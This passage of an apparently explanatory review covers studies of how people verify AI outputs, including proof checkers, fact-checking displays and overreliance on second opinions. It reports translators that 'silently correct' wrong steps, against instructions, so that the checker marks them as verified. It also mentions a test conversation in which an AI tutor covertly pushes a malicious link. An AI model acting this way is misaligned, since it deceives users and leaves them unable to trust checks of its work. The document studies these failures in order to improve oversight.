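Three people accepted a wrong suggestion for the letter-pair task, which the researchers counted as overreliance. All three were in the group without live values and missed that the code handled ties incorrectly. One never ran the code. The other two ran one suggestion on the one input they had been given. One of those two also relied on a comment describing alphabetical ordering that the code did not implement.

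In the dog task, three people, all in the group without live values, ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. Ferdowsi and colleagues counted these cases as underreliance, though running out of time is not the same as rejecting a right answer.

Across the two tasks, there were six failures without live values and none with them, but these totals overstate the evidence. One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. The difference between the groups was not significant for either task (p = .206 for each). If live values had no effect, a split at least this uneven on either task would occur about one time in five.

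Five of the eight people with live values found the error because the intermediate values showed several letter pairs tied with the same count. Only one person in the other group found it that way. The display showed the equal counts but didn't mark anything as wrong, so people had to remember what the task said about ties. Similarly, a display of the bicycle program's values might show "amount taxed: 240" just below "sale price: 204".

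Live values also made the dog task feel less demanding and less frustrating, but they did not significantly change the effort people reported on the letter-pair task. Both tasks were small and self-contained, and all participants could read Python. The AI suggestions date from 2023, so the study is better evidence of how people miss errors than of how often today's models make them.

### Letting a model write the test

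Many users can't write a test or choose a revealing input. MUSE, which Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, built to work alongside an AI agent that analyses data, does both for them:

1. The user highlights a result and selects "Help me verify".
2. MUSE reads the related files and suggests several ways to check the result.
3. The user picks one.
4. MUSE writes a script if one is needed and runs it without changing the agent's own files.

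In the researchers' example, an imaginary sales manager reads that a forecasting model has an R² of 0.9296. R² measures how closely predictions match actual sales, and 1 is a perfect match. He doesn't know the measure well, so he picks the option that seems quickest and recomputes it with a script. The script gets the same number, which reassures him.

Recomputing the number rules out a mistake in the calculation, but it doesn't show that the agent tested the forecasting model fairly. If the agent had tested the model on the same sales records the model learned from, R² would be misleadingly high and the script could still reproduce it exactly. To catch that, the manager would have needed a different check, and he had little basis for choosing one.

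Chen and colleagues tested MUSE with 15 people from various academic fields, nine of whom had little technical background. Five used MUSE, five saw the agent's raw logs, and five used an interface based on DiLLS, an earlier tool that summarizes an agent's work in layers. Everyone had 30 minutes for each of two data-analysis tasks.

| | Raw logs | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 50% | 90% | 90% |
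| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average warnings fixed | no warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

People who used MUSE found it easier to verify results than either of the other groups did, and they trusted the results more. But they completed no more tasks correctly than people with DiLLS, which had no verification feature. They used MUSE's verification feature only five times across ten tasks, and the study didn't measure how many errors those checks found. Because they used it so rarely, some of the extra trust may have come from having the option to verify, or from other parts of the interface.

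Both MUSE and the DiLLS interface warned users about suspicious steps. More than half of the warnings concerned assumptions about the data that the agent hadn't verified, such as how the tables were organized. People acted most consistently on warnings about how the agent had tested its model, which had an obvious fix. They were less likely to act on warnings that required them to judge what the data meant. The bicycle error requires the same kind of judgment, because fixing it depends on knowing what "adds 8% tax" refers to.

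### What Lean receives

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every inference follows Lean's rules. When a model writes a proof and the kernel accepts it, the reader doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning. But most users can't read Lean, so a model usually has to translate the solver's step first. Here are two ways to translate step 3 of the bicycle problem, written in ordinary notation:

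| Assumptions | Conclusion | What Lean can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| List price = 240; tax = 0.08 × list price | Tax = 19.20 | The conclusion follows |
| Sale price = 204; tax = 0.08 × sale price | Tax = 19.20 | The conclusion is false |

The first version uses the tax rule from the solver's own line, and the second uses the rule from the problem. Lean checks both correctly, so the result depends entirely on which version the translator writes.

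A translator can also give Lean too large a piece of the argument to check. If a proof derives B from A and then C from B, a strong proving program may prove C from A in a different way. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that either of the original steps was right. If a display put a tick beside both steps, the ticks would be based on a different proof.

### LeanSide checked students' own proofs

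The most detailed study of people using a proof checker without knowing its language is from October 2026. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, tested their system with students in an advanced linear algebra course. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, and LeanSide then checks it:

1. A model splits the proof into small steps and makes vague references explicit.
2. It translates each step that makes a claim into a Lean statement.
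3. Another part of the system tries to prove each statement, and Lean checks the proof.
4. A model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language. It doesn't see the student's original wording, so it can't simply copy it.
5. The student sees the restated step with a green mark if Lean accepted the proof, or an error message if the system couldn't find one.

The restated step lets a student notice when the system has checked something they didn't write. Students submitted 137 proofs across 23 sessions. Experts who knew the course compared the system's translations and marks with their own judgments.

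| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps marked wrong | 40 of 1,020 | 3.9% |
| Fully correct proofs marked as containing an error | 11 of 56 | 19.6% |
| Correct steps translated unfaithfully | 18 of 1,038 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect steps translated unfaithfully | 22 of 117 | 18.8% |

A translation is *faithful* if it keeps the original's meaning, including any mistake. About 4% of correct steps got a false alarm. About 20% of correct proofs did too, because one false alarm on a step is enough to flag the whole proof. Some false alarms occurred because the student took an unusual route. To respond quickly, LeanSide used fast models with a library of facts built around the expected solutions, and it often couldn't prove a valid step outside that library. Guo and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce these false alarms.

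The translation errors are more worrying, because they were about eleven times as common on incorrect steps as on correct ones. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't fit. Lean rejects such a statement before anyone tries to prove it, so the translator kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it as well formed. In doing so, it added the missing transpose, despite instructions to preserve students' mistakes.

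LeanSide could then prove the corrected statement and show a green mark beside the student's incorrect step. The researchers measured the accuracy of the marks only on faithful translations, so they didn't count these cases as misses. Among faithfully translated steps, the system passed only one incorrect step, which it mistook for a restatement of a known fact and didn't check.

### Students caught most of the system's mistakes

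The students judged the system's feedback well, agreeing with the experts on 91% of accurate feedback and 99% of inaccurate feedback. When an error message concerned a step they could confirm themselves, they usually concluded that the system was at fault. They also recognized 87% of faithful translations and 83% of unfaithful ones.

In 11 revisions, a translation error even helped, because the student noticed that the restated step differed from what they had written, looked again and found their own mistake. But in three cases students missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the step was green and they were concentrating on the steps with error messages. In all three cases, they then made revisions that didn't help.

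Error messages were often hard to use even when they were right. Experts judged that 61 of 97 messages about individual steps described the actual mistake. Many of the rest described a technical detail far below the level at which the student was thinking. One student was sure that a matrix could have a norm (a measure of its size) and dismissed a correct message about it. He reconsidered only after reading in another message that a matrix and a single number can't be equal. Of the 87 revisions the researchers analysed, 52 led to progress.

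Unsure students did not immediately become more confident when their proof was fully verified. One, who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, reacted with "Oh, it says it's correct, that's surprising." Confidence rose mainly after students checked that each restated step matched what they had meant. LeanSide requires this check before a student submits an assignment, and students mark every step as "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant." Most students did this only at the end, after dealing with the error messages, so some unfaithful translations misled them before then.

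The Lean code itself was little help. At the end of the session, the researchers showed students how to read it, and 20 of the 23 said it was good to know the code existed but they didn't need anything in it. One of the other three learned from the code's comments that a step marked green as verified was true only because both sides equaled zero, so it didn't support the argument the student had in mind.

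These students were checking their own reasoning rather than a model's, so they knew what they meant by each step and could compare the restated version with that. A bicycle customer would have to compare the restated step with a line that someone else wrote, and might not fully understand either. The students were also studying the subject, and after every round the researchers asked them whether each restated step was faithful, a reminder that ordinary users don't get. The study had no group that worked without Lean, so it doesn't show how much the proof checker improved the proofs.

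### Silent correction

Steps written by models have the same translation problem. Two months before the LeanSide study, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested how well eight models translate reasoning steps into Lean. They distinguish three ways in which a valid Lean statement can be unfaithful:

- *Error induction* turns a correct step into a false statement, which leads to a false alarm.
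- *Silent correction* turns an incorrect step into a true statement, which leads to a miss.
- *Semantic drift* changes the meaning without changing whether the statement is true.

In the bicycle example, silent correction would change the solver's third line to "the tax is 0.08 × 204 = 16.32". Lean would accept the corrected line, and the customer would see a proof checker's tick beside the solver's original, incorrect figure of 19.20.

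To measure these errors without paying experts to write correct translations, the researchers took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as error-free. A model changed each step slightly to make it false. Each translator received both versions, and a separate program tried to prove or refute the translations. If the program proves the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed the step's meaning.

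In one pair of correct and false steps, x is a real number for which 3ˣ = 5. The researchers created the false step by changing a 45 to 51. When Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, translated the false step, it declared x to be a natural number, which it hadn't done for the correct one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumptions were contradictory, and any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. The false step therefore became provable, and Lean's result would have given the reader no warning.

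All four models trained specifically for translation often silently corrected errors. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to correct false ones. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training such models to produce statements that Lean can prove. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected fewer errors.

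The researchers combine the failures into one score, which is a lower bound on how often a translator is unfaithful:

U = (E + C) / 2 + F

E is the share of correct steps whose translations the program refuted, and C is the share of false steps whose translations it proved. F is the share of all steps for which the translator produced no valid Lean statement. If E were 2%, C 30% and F 5%, U would be 21%. The true rate could be higher, because the proving program may fail to prove or refute some statements and the test can't detect semantic drift. For example, a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every correct step and "0 = 1" for every false one would get a perfect score.

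The combined score can also hide silent corrections, the failure that matters most to a reader. Goedel made silent corrections but still had the best score of the four specialized models, because it made few errors of the other kinds. A silent correction gives the reader a reason to trust a wrong step, whereas an interface can mark a step "not checked" when the translator produces no valid statement.

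### Can software catch an unfaithful translation?

FaithformBench can compare translators because its researchers already know which steps are false. A user's interface doesn't have that information, so it needs to check each translation as it comes. FaithSieve does this with a gate, a model that compares the Lean statement with the original claim before the system uses any result from Lean. The gate's score is

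S = √(P × K) × H

where P measures how well the statement preserves the assumptions, K how well it preserves the conclusion, and H how well it preserves the overall meaning, including the direction of the inference. Suppose a translation of step 3 keeps the 8% rate but loses the fact that the sale price is 204. With invented scores of 0.5 for P, 1 for K and 0.8 for H, S is 0.57. If the score is too low, the system revises the translation and tries again.

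Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 proofs that GPT-4o had written for olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory. The system had to identify the first wrong step or determine that the proof was correct. All the reported results used GPT-5.4 as the underlying model.

| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| One direct judgment by the model | 72.3% |
| Small steps reviewed by the model, without Lean or the arithmetic checker | 73.4% |
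| FaithSieve with a loosened gate | 70.9% |
| Full FaithSieve | 81.4% |

With the gate loosened, the system did slightly worse than a model working without Lean, because proofs of the wrong statements misled it. With the gate in place, it wrongly flagged 14 of the 153 correct proofs, compared with 33 for direct judgment. Both methods missed eight of the 197 flawed proofs.

The gate is far from reliable, though. Two experts reviewed 135 of the translations and found 20 unfaithful ones, 13 of which the gate had accepted. Some of those 13 translations added assumptions that made the claim easier to prove, while others weakened the claim or made it trivial. About one in nine of the statements that passed the gate did not mean what the original step meant. The gate is itself a model's judgment, so a tick from Lean still depends partly on a model.

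The full system also used about 137 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as a direct judgment, and it allowed up to ten minutes for a single proof attempt. That much computation and time may be acceptable for checking a research proof, but not for checking a simple calculation such as the price of a bicycle. Neither the FaithSieve study nor the FaithformBench study included readers, and both cover only mathematics.

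The two proof-checking systems also treat a failed proof differently. LeanSide shows an error message when it can't prove a step, which is one reason it raised false alarms on valid but unusual steps. FaithSieve treats a failed attempt as inconclusive, and counts Lean's result against a step only if Lean confirms a proof that the claim is false. For readers who can't tell whether the step is wrong or the prover is too weak, "could not check" is a more accurate label than an error message.

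An interface could also replace the tick with the statement that Lean confirmed. Beside step 3, the customer would read "Confirmed: if the tax is charged on $240, it is $19.20." This shows the customer the doubtful assumption, which they can compare with the problem without reading any Lean. The LeanSide results suggest that people can make this comparison for their own reasoning when asked to. No one has yet tested whether they would do it for a model's reasoning.

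## Does the user end up relying on the second model?

People who see a checker's verdict tend to follow it, even when it is wrong. If they see only the sources the checker found, they seem to use them and still judge for themselves. The most detailed evidence comes from a Google DeepMind experiment that showed people different parts of one checker's output. Most participants in this and the related studies were paid raters, and none were reading flags beside a reasoning trace, so the results show how people treat a model's second opinion in general.

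### One fact-check, ten displays

Jain and colleagues trained a checker, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge single sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. The checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotes, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. To measure its confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and calculated how many of the usable runs agreed with the most common verdict. This is part of a sample output for a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C:

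| Part of the output | Example |
|---|---|
| Search results | Pages found for "recommended daily value of vitamin c" |
| Evidence | One quote says adults need 40 mg a day, and another says 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg |
| Reasoning | Strawberries therefore count as a good source |
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

People recruited through Prolific rated the accuracy of sentences and could search the web. One group had no help, eight groups saw different selections of these parts, and one group saw two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts. The groups averaged 72 people, and each person was in only one. The interface repeatedly warned people that the checker's output could be misleading.

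The main results cover the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right for 60.5% of them, judged by the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the checker was right | Correct when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
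| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without help, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which also fits the other figures in that row. The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row, because the paper shows that result only as a bar in a chart.

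The display of search results with evidence was the only one that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the checker was right and showed no sign of harm when the checker was wrong. But people with this display never saw the checker's verdict, and the quotes they did see may have been good even when the checker drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when the evidence itself is misleading.

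Adding reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the checker was right and lowered it by about 16 when the checker was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. A verdict shown without reasoning or confidence also raised accuracy when it was right. When it was wrong, it lowered accuracy by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant.

Showing people the checker's confidence didn't stop them from relying on wrong verdicts. The groups that saw confidence figures saw a low one for each of these 280 verdicts, yet they still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. People who saw reasoning and verdicts also kept following wrong verdicts when the researchers offered to double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

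Seeing opposite verdicts neither helped people when the checker was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. They may have ignored the two outputs, which together were twice as long as any other display. The checker had not been trained to argue for both sides, so one with that training might have more effect.

All the displays slowed people down, including evidence, which improved accuracy. A paid rater may accept the extra time more readily than someone who just wants an answer.

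### Does evidence protect people from a wrong verdict?

If sources are easy to open, people might use them to catch a bad verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 native English speakers from Prolific to assess eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. A small open model gave a verdict and a certainty percentage for each claim, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

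| Explanation shown | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the model's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, so the explanations didn't clearly increase overreliance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepMind result, because the studies made different comparisons. Jain and colleagues compared people who saw reasoning and verdicts with people who saw neither. In the fact-checking study, everyone saw a verdict and had the documents, so it couldn't test whether the verdict itself misled people or what effect the evidence had. Participants could also easily reject a verdict by answering "do more research", because they didn't have to do the research.

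In both studies, people valued evidence. In the study by Warren and colleagues, participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The researchers cite earlier work in which only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Putting the text on the same screen probably made a large difference.

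But explanations also reduced how much people read. About 83% of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those with one. The medical study found a similar drop in outside checking among people who saw step scores.

An early trial of the experiment also suggests that the question people answer affects what they pay attention to. When the researchers asked three testers whether each claim was true or false, the testers often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to get people to engage with the verdict. Similarly, asking users "Is this verdict right?" may draw their attention to the checker, while asking "Does the tax apply to the sale price?" may draw it to the problem.

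### Suggested answers helped mostly when they were right

The DeepMind study covers only fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of questions, including logic puzzles, long reading passages, expert science and conversations in which an AI might be behaving deceptively. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, suggested its two most likely answers and briefly explained each. Forty-six Prolific raters with experience of evaluating AI saw these suggestions. The results below are for 122 questions from the set on which the model was least confident.

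| Questions | No help | Two suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| Model's main answer right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's main answer wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The model alone scored 37.7%, so the suggestions brought people up to about its level. Accuracy rose by a significant 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point gain on those it got wrong was not significant. The overall improvement was smaller when the researchers took the majority answer of three people, with accuracy rising from 35.2% to 38.5%, or four more questions out of 122.

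When the model's main answer was wrong, participants still adopted a suggestion 61.0% of the time. Those who did were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, while those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as overreliance, which is plausible, but right suggestions would help people more than wrong ones even if people judged every suggestion carefully. Unlike the wrong verdicts in the DeepMind study, wrong suggestions didn't lower average accuracy. Accuracy had less room to fall here because people got only 19.3% of those questions right without help.

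The suggestions misled the majority on some questions. On 24 questions, the majority accepted a correct suggestion that the unaided group had missed. On 15 others, the majority was right without suggestions but wrong with them. Suggestions helped most when people could check them quickly, for example by looking for one detail in a long story. They did more harm on tedious tasks, where people could accept a suggestion instead of working carefully.

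In another condition, GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones, passed those it was unsure about to people, and combined the results into a final answer. This scored 26.3%, slightly below people working alone. People can't correct an error if the second model directs all their attention elsewhere. For example, in one conversation an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided the task into ten questions about gardening, the tutor's apparent subject, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

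### More research can make people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues studied people who questioned or researched a single model's answers, with no separate checker. In their first study, people initially gave the model's answer about a 53% chance of being right, which rose to about 81% after they talked to the model. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they could partly tell the two apart, but not well enough to match the model's own accuracy.

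Each of the 192 participants got one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers first tested it. Even so, 72 participants chose the right answer. The researchers read those conversations and found that in 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, participants had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together information from its replies, or both. These 40 participants did detect errors, but a more consistent model would produce fewer contradictions for them to catch.

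In the second study, web research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even when they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer they gave. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any part of an answer made people more confident in the whole. In the bicycle example, a customer could confirm that the tax rate is 8%, feel reassured, and still pay tax on the wrong price.

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw AI answers. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. The group was tiny, and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random. Still, the results raise the possibility that GPT-4's answers made people who researched carefully more confident without making them more accurate.

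### Does it help if users ask for the second opinion?

A user who chooses when to see a second opinion might save it for doubtful answers. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly.

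In the first experiment, 428 people saw the AI's answer either alone or with another person's opinion. The second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

This is more worrying because the second opinions were often wrong. The researchers chose three sets, which agreed with the AI often, about half the time or rarely. Their rates of agreement when the AI was right and when it was wrong imply that they were correct about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time respectively. The last set was worse than guessing, yet it reduced overreliance on the AI the most. Any source that disagrees with the AI often enough can reduce overreliance, so a reduction doesn't show that people have become better at spotting errors.

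In the second experiment, 516 people saw similar opinions, labelled as coming from either another person or another AI. The label made no significant difference. All the opinions actually came from people, so the experiment didn't test the kinds of mistakes a real second model would make.

The third experiment, with 336 people, put the second opinion behind a "Request" button. Only 34% of people with the button ever used it when the second opinions often agreed with the AI, and 38.8% when the opinions rarely agreed. Across everyone who had the button, underreliance rose and overreliance didn't fall significantly.

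The encouraging result comes from an exploratory comparison. Lu and colleagues took the 31 people who had requested at least one opinion from the set that often agreed with the AI, and matched them with similar people who had no button. Those who asked followed wrong AI answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and didn't reject significantly more right answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but that difference could be due to chance. People who decide to ask may also differ from others in ways the matching missed.

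Participants were only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong (50.6% of those reviews, against 46.5% of the others in the same group). In the first experiment, the median participant finished 20 reviews of 280 to 300 words each in just under three minutes, so many can't have read them closely. That makes the results more relevant to hurried users than to people checking something important.

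### Practised raters gained nothing from the evidence

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who had more practice at fact-checking. On the 280 difficult sentences, raters without help got 74.1% right, up from 67.3%. Seeing evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Raters who saw the full output, including verdicts and confidence, got 70.0% right, significantly worse than without help.

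The raters had improved with practice, but the checker was still right only 60.5% of the time, so its verdicts could do more harm. The group of raters also changed between rounds, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a display that helps novices may become useless or harmful to them after a few weeks of work.

This also complicates the study's best-known result. In a test on all 1,918 sentences, the researchers let the checker decide the ones it was most confident about and used the majority view of several human raters for the other 280.

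| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority view | 80.6% |
| Checker alone | 87.7% |
| Checker, with unaided people on difficult sentences | 89.3% |
| Checker, with people using evidence on difficult sentences | 91.3% |
| Later round: checker, with practised unaided people | 90.3% |
| Later round: checker, with practised people using evidence | 90.5% |

Sharing the work between people and the checker produced complementary performance, which CriticGPT's contractors didn't manage on severe bugs. The extra two points from evidence are less certain. The 91.3% came from a round open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. When practised participants worked with and without evidence in the same later round, the difference was only 0.2 points. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on.

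An individual user doesn't have a panel of raters, but in the later round one practised rater per difficult sentence was enough to reach 89.7%. An interface could likewise give a verdict when the checker is reliable and show only evidence when its confidence is low.

That depends on the checker being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. When Xu and colleagues tried similar routing across their wider range of tasks, accuracy rose by 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, but their study was too small to establish a gain of that size. On the deception questions, the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was not useful for deciding when people should take over.

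### How to tell error detection from deference

A rise in accuracy could mean that people found more errors or that they copied a better judge. One way to separate these is to work out what copying alone would do. Suppose people adopt the checker's verdict on a random share d of questions and otherwise judge as they would without help. If their unaided accuracy is u_R when the checker is right and u_W when it is wrong, their new accuracy would be

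when the checker is right: d + (1 − d) × u_R

when the checker is wrong: (1 − d) × u_W

In the DeepMind study, u_R was 71.3% and u_W was 61.5%. We can calculate d from the gain on sentences the checker got right, then use d to predict how well people do on sentences the checker got wrong.

| Display | Correct when the checker was right | Copying predicts, when it was wrong | People actually scored |
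|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 44% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | 30% | about 45% |

Copying can't explain the evidence result, which is 20 points higher than predicted. With verdicts, people also did better than random copying would produce, so they must have used some judgment about when to follow the checker. But they did much worse than people who had no checker. The calculation is rough, especially for the second row, and it doesn't work well when there are two suggested answers, because someone can copy the second one and be right.

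People can also outperform a model without becoming better at judging it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than the model alone or people alone. On general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. One possible explanation is that successful participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

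A good test of error detection would record people's judgments before and after they see the checker's output, and ask them to identify the faulty step and explain what is wrong with it. It would include errors that the checker misses and correct steps that it flags, because someone who only copies the checker should get both wrong. It would also compare people's scores with the scores they would get by accepting every verdict, a baseline that Recchia and colleagues argue these methods should have to beat.

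### When following the checker is reasonable

Copying the checker can be the right choice. Suppose a checker answers a set of yes-or-no questions more accurately than the user does. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Their accuracy differs only because of these disagreements, so the checker must be right in more than half of them. A user who has no other way to tell when the checker is right will do best by always siding with it.

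The second model can be much more accurate than the user. Across all 1,918 sentences in the DeepMind study, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%, so a user who simply followed the checker would get about 13 more sentences right out of every 100. Practised raters were right 82.7% of the time. In the study by Xu and colleagues, only the model was right on roughly 28% of questions, and only the human majority was right on 8.9%. Siding with the model would have been correct in about three out of four of those cases. People rely on calculators in the same way, and they aren't expected to redo the multiplication by hand.

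The argument depends on the checker being more accurate than the user on the question at hand, though, and a checker that is more accurate on average can still be less accurate on some questions. On the 280 difficult sentences, people did better than the checker. An unaided rater and the checker would disagree on about 42 of every 100 of these sentences, and the rater would be right on about 24 of those 42, so always siding with the checker would make the rater less accurate. Users therefore need to know how reliable the checker is on questions like theirs, and few interfaces could currently tell them.

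The user's own accuracy also depends on how easy the question is to check. Once the bicycle customer has reread the problem, they have better grounds for a decision than the checker's track record, so they have little reason to defer to it. For a translation from an unfamiliar language, or a legal question the user has no time to research, the checker may well be the user's best guide.

The argument for deferring is weaker for raters. A user wants the right answer, and it doesn't matter much whether it comes from their own judgment or a second model. But a developer pays raters for judgment that the model can't supply. If raters copy the checker, the developer is paying for an opinion it already has, and the checker's mistakes enter the training data with a person's approval. A display that serves users well could therefore be a bad choice for raters.

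## What happens when the critic is wrong?

A critic's mistake can spoil a correct answer or protect a wrong one. In the bicycle problem, there are four possible cases:

| | Critic accepts the step | Critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 is right (price 204) | The customer keeps 204 | False alarm: the customer may replace 204 with a wrong price |
| Step 3 is wrong (tax 19.20) | Miss: two models now seem to agree on 19.20 | The customer can correct the tax to 16.32 |

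A critic can also flag a real error but give the wrong reason. For example, it might correctly flag step 3 as wrong, but give the tax rate as 10% in its comment. A customer who follows the comment will replace 19.20 with 24 and get a total of 228, which is further from the correct total of 220.32 than the solver's 223.20.

Or suppose the critic flags step 2 and misses step 3. The customer rereads 240 − 36 = 204, sees that it is correct, decides the critic is wrong and pays 223.20. A test that measures only whether the critic flagged the flawed solution would count both flags as successes.

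### False alarms make people doubt every flag

Researchers who study alarms distinguish two ways of trusting one, which Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls *compliance* and *reliance*. Compliance means acting on a warning. Reliance, used more narrowly here than usual, means doing nothing because there was no warning. A user complies with the critic by changing a step it flagged, and relies on it by leaving an unflagged step alone.

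Many workplaces have alarms that often go off for no reason. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes this to a fail-safe approach, in which designers set thresholds very low so that the alarm misses as few critical events as possible. After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

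In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Their 32 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for readings outside a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. One group had no alarm, and the others each had a spoken alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both unreliable alarms were right on 60% of the 80 trials, and students knew which kind of error to expect. In the last column, a higher d′ means students were better at telling failures from normal readings.

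| Alarm | False alarms | Missed failures | Time to report a failure | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students with an alert prone to false alarms did worse on both measures than students with no alarm. Even when the alert was right, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target worse while the alert was silent. This alert never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded, but the false alarms had made them distrust the alert when it was silent as well as when it sounded.

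These students stayed attentive when using the miss-prone alert. They responded to its rare warnings in 0.37 seconds and overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. They had been told that it would miss failures, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their response was correct.

The groups had only about eight students each, and reading a gauge is much simpler than judging an argument. The cry-wolf effect also doesn't always appear. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people looking for road hazards ignored the warning sounds whether their reliability was high or low.

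Chatbot users rarely get the feedback that these students got. They can discover a false alarm by checking the flagged step, but when the critic misses an error, no flag prompts them to check. They may therefore learn to distrust flags but not unmarked steps.

### Missed cancers that readers might have found alone

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied what happens when the software misses a cancer. Twenty British professional mammogram readers examined 60 cases with CAD's marks and decided which patients to recall for more tests. Half the patients had cancer.

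All 20 readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers. For the new test, the researchers chose cases in which the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers, but they didn't tell the readers this. Another 19 readers later judged the same cases without the software. The table shows how often each group made the right decision.

| Type of case | Without CAD | With CAD |
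|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no mark | 46% | 21% |
| No cancer, marked | 87% | 92% |
| No cancer, no mark | 88% | 94% |

Readers with computer-aided detection (CAD) recalled fewer than half as many of the cancers it left unmarked as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see on the images, but after the researchers removed six such cases from the analysis, readers with CAD still recalled 33% of the rest, compared with 54% for readers without it.

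The second row covers cancers where the software marked the wrong place on the image. Readers with CAD recalled fewer of these cancers than readers without it. Studies rarely measure the effect of a misplaced flag. A flag on the wrong step of a reasoning trace might mislead people in the same way, but no one has tested this.

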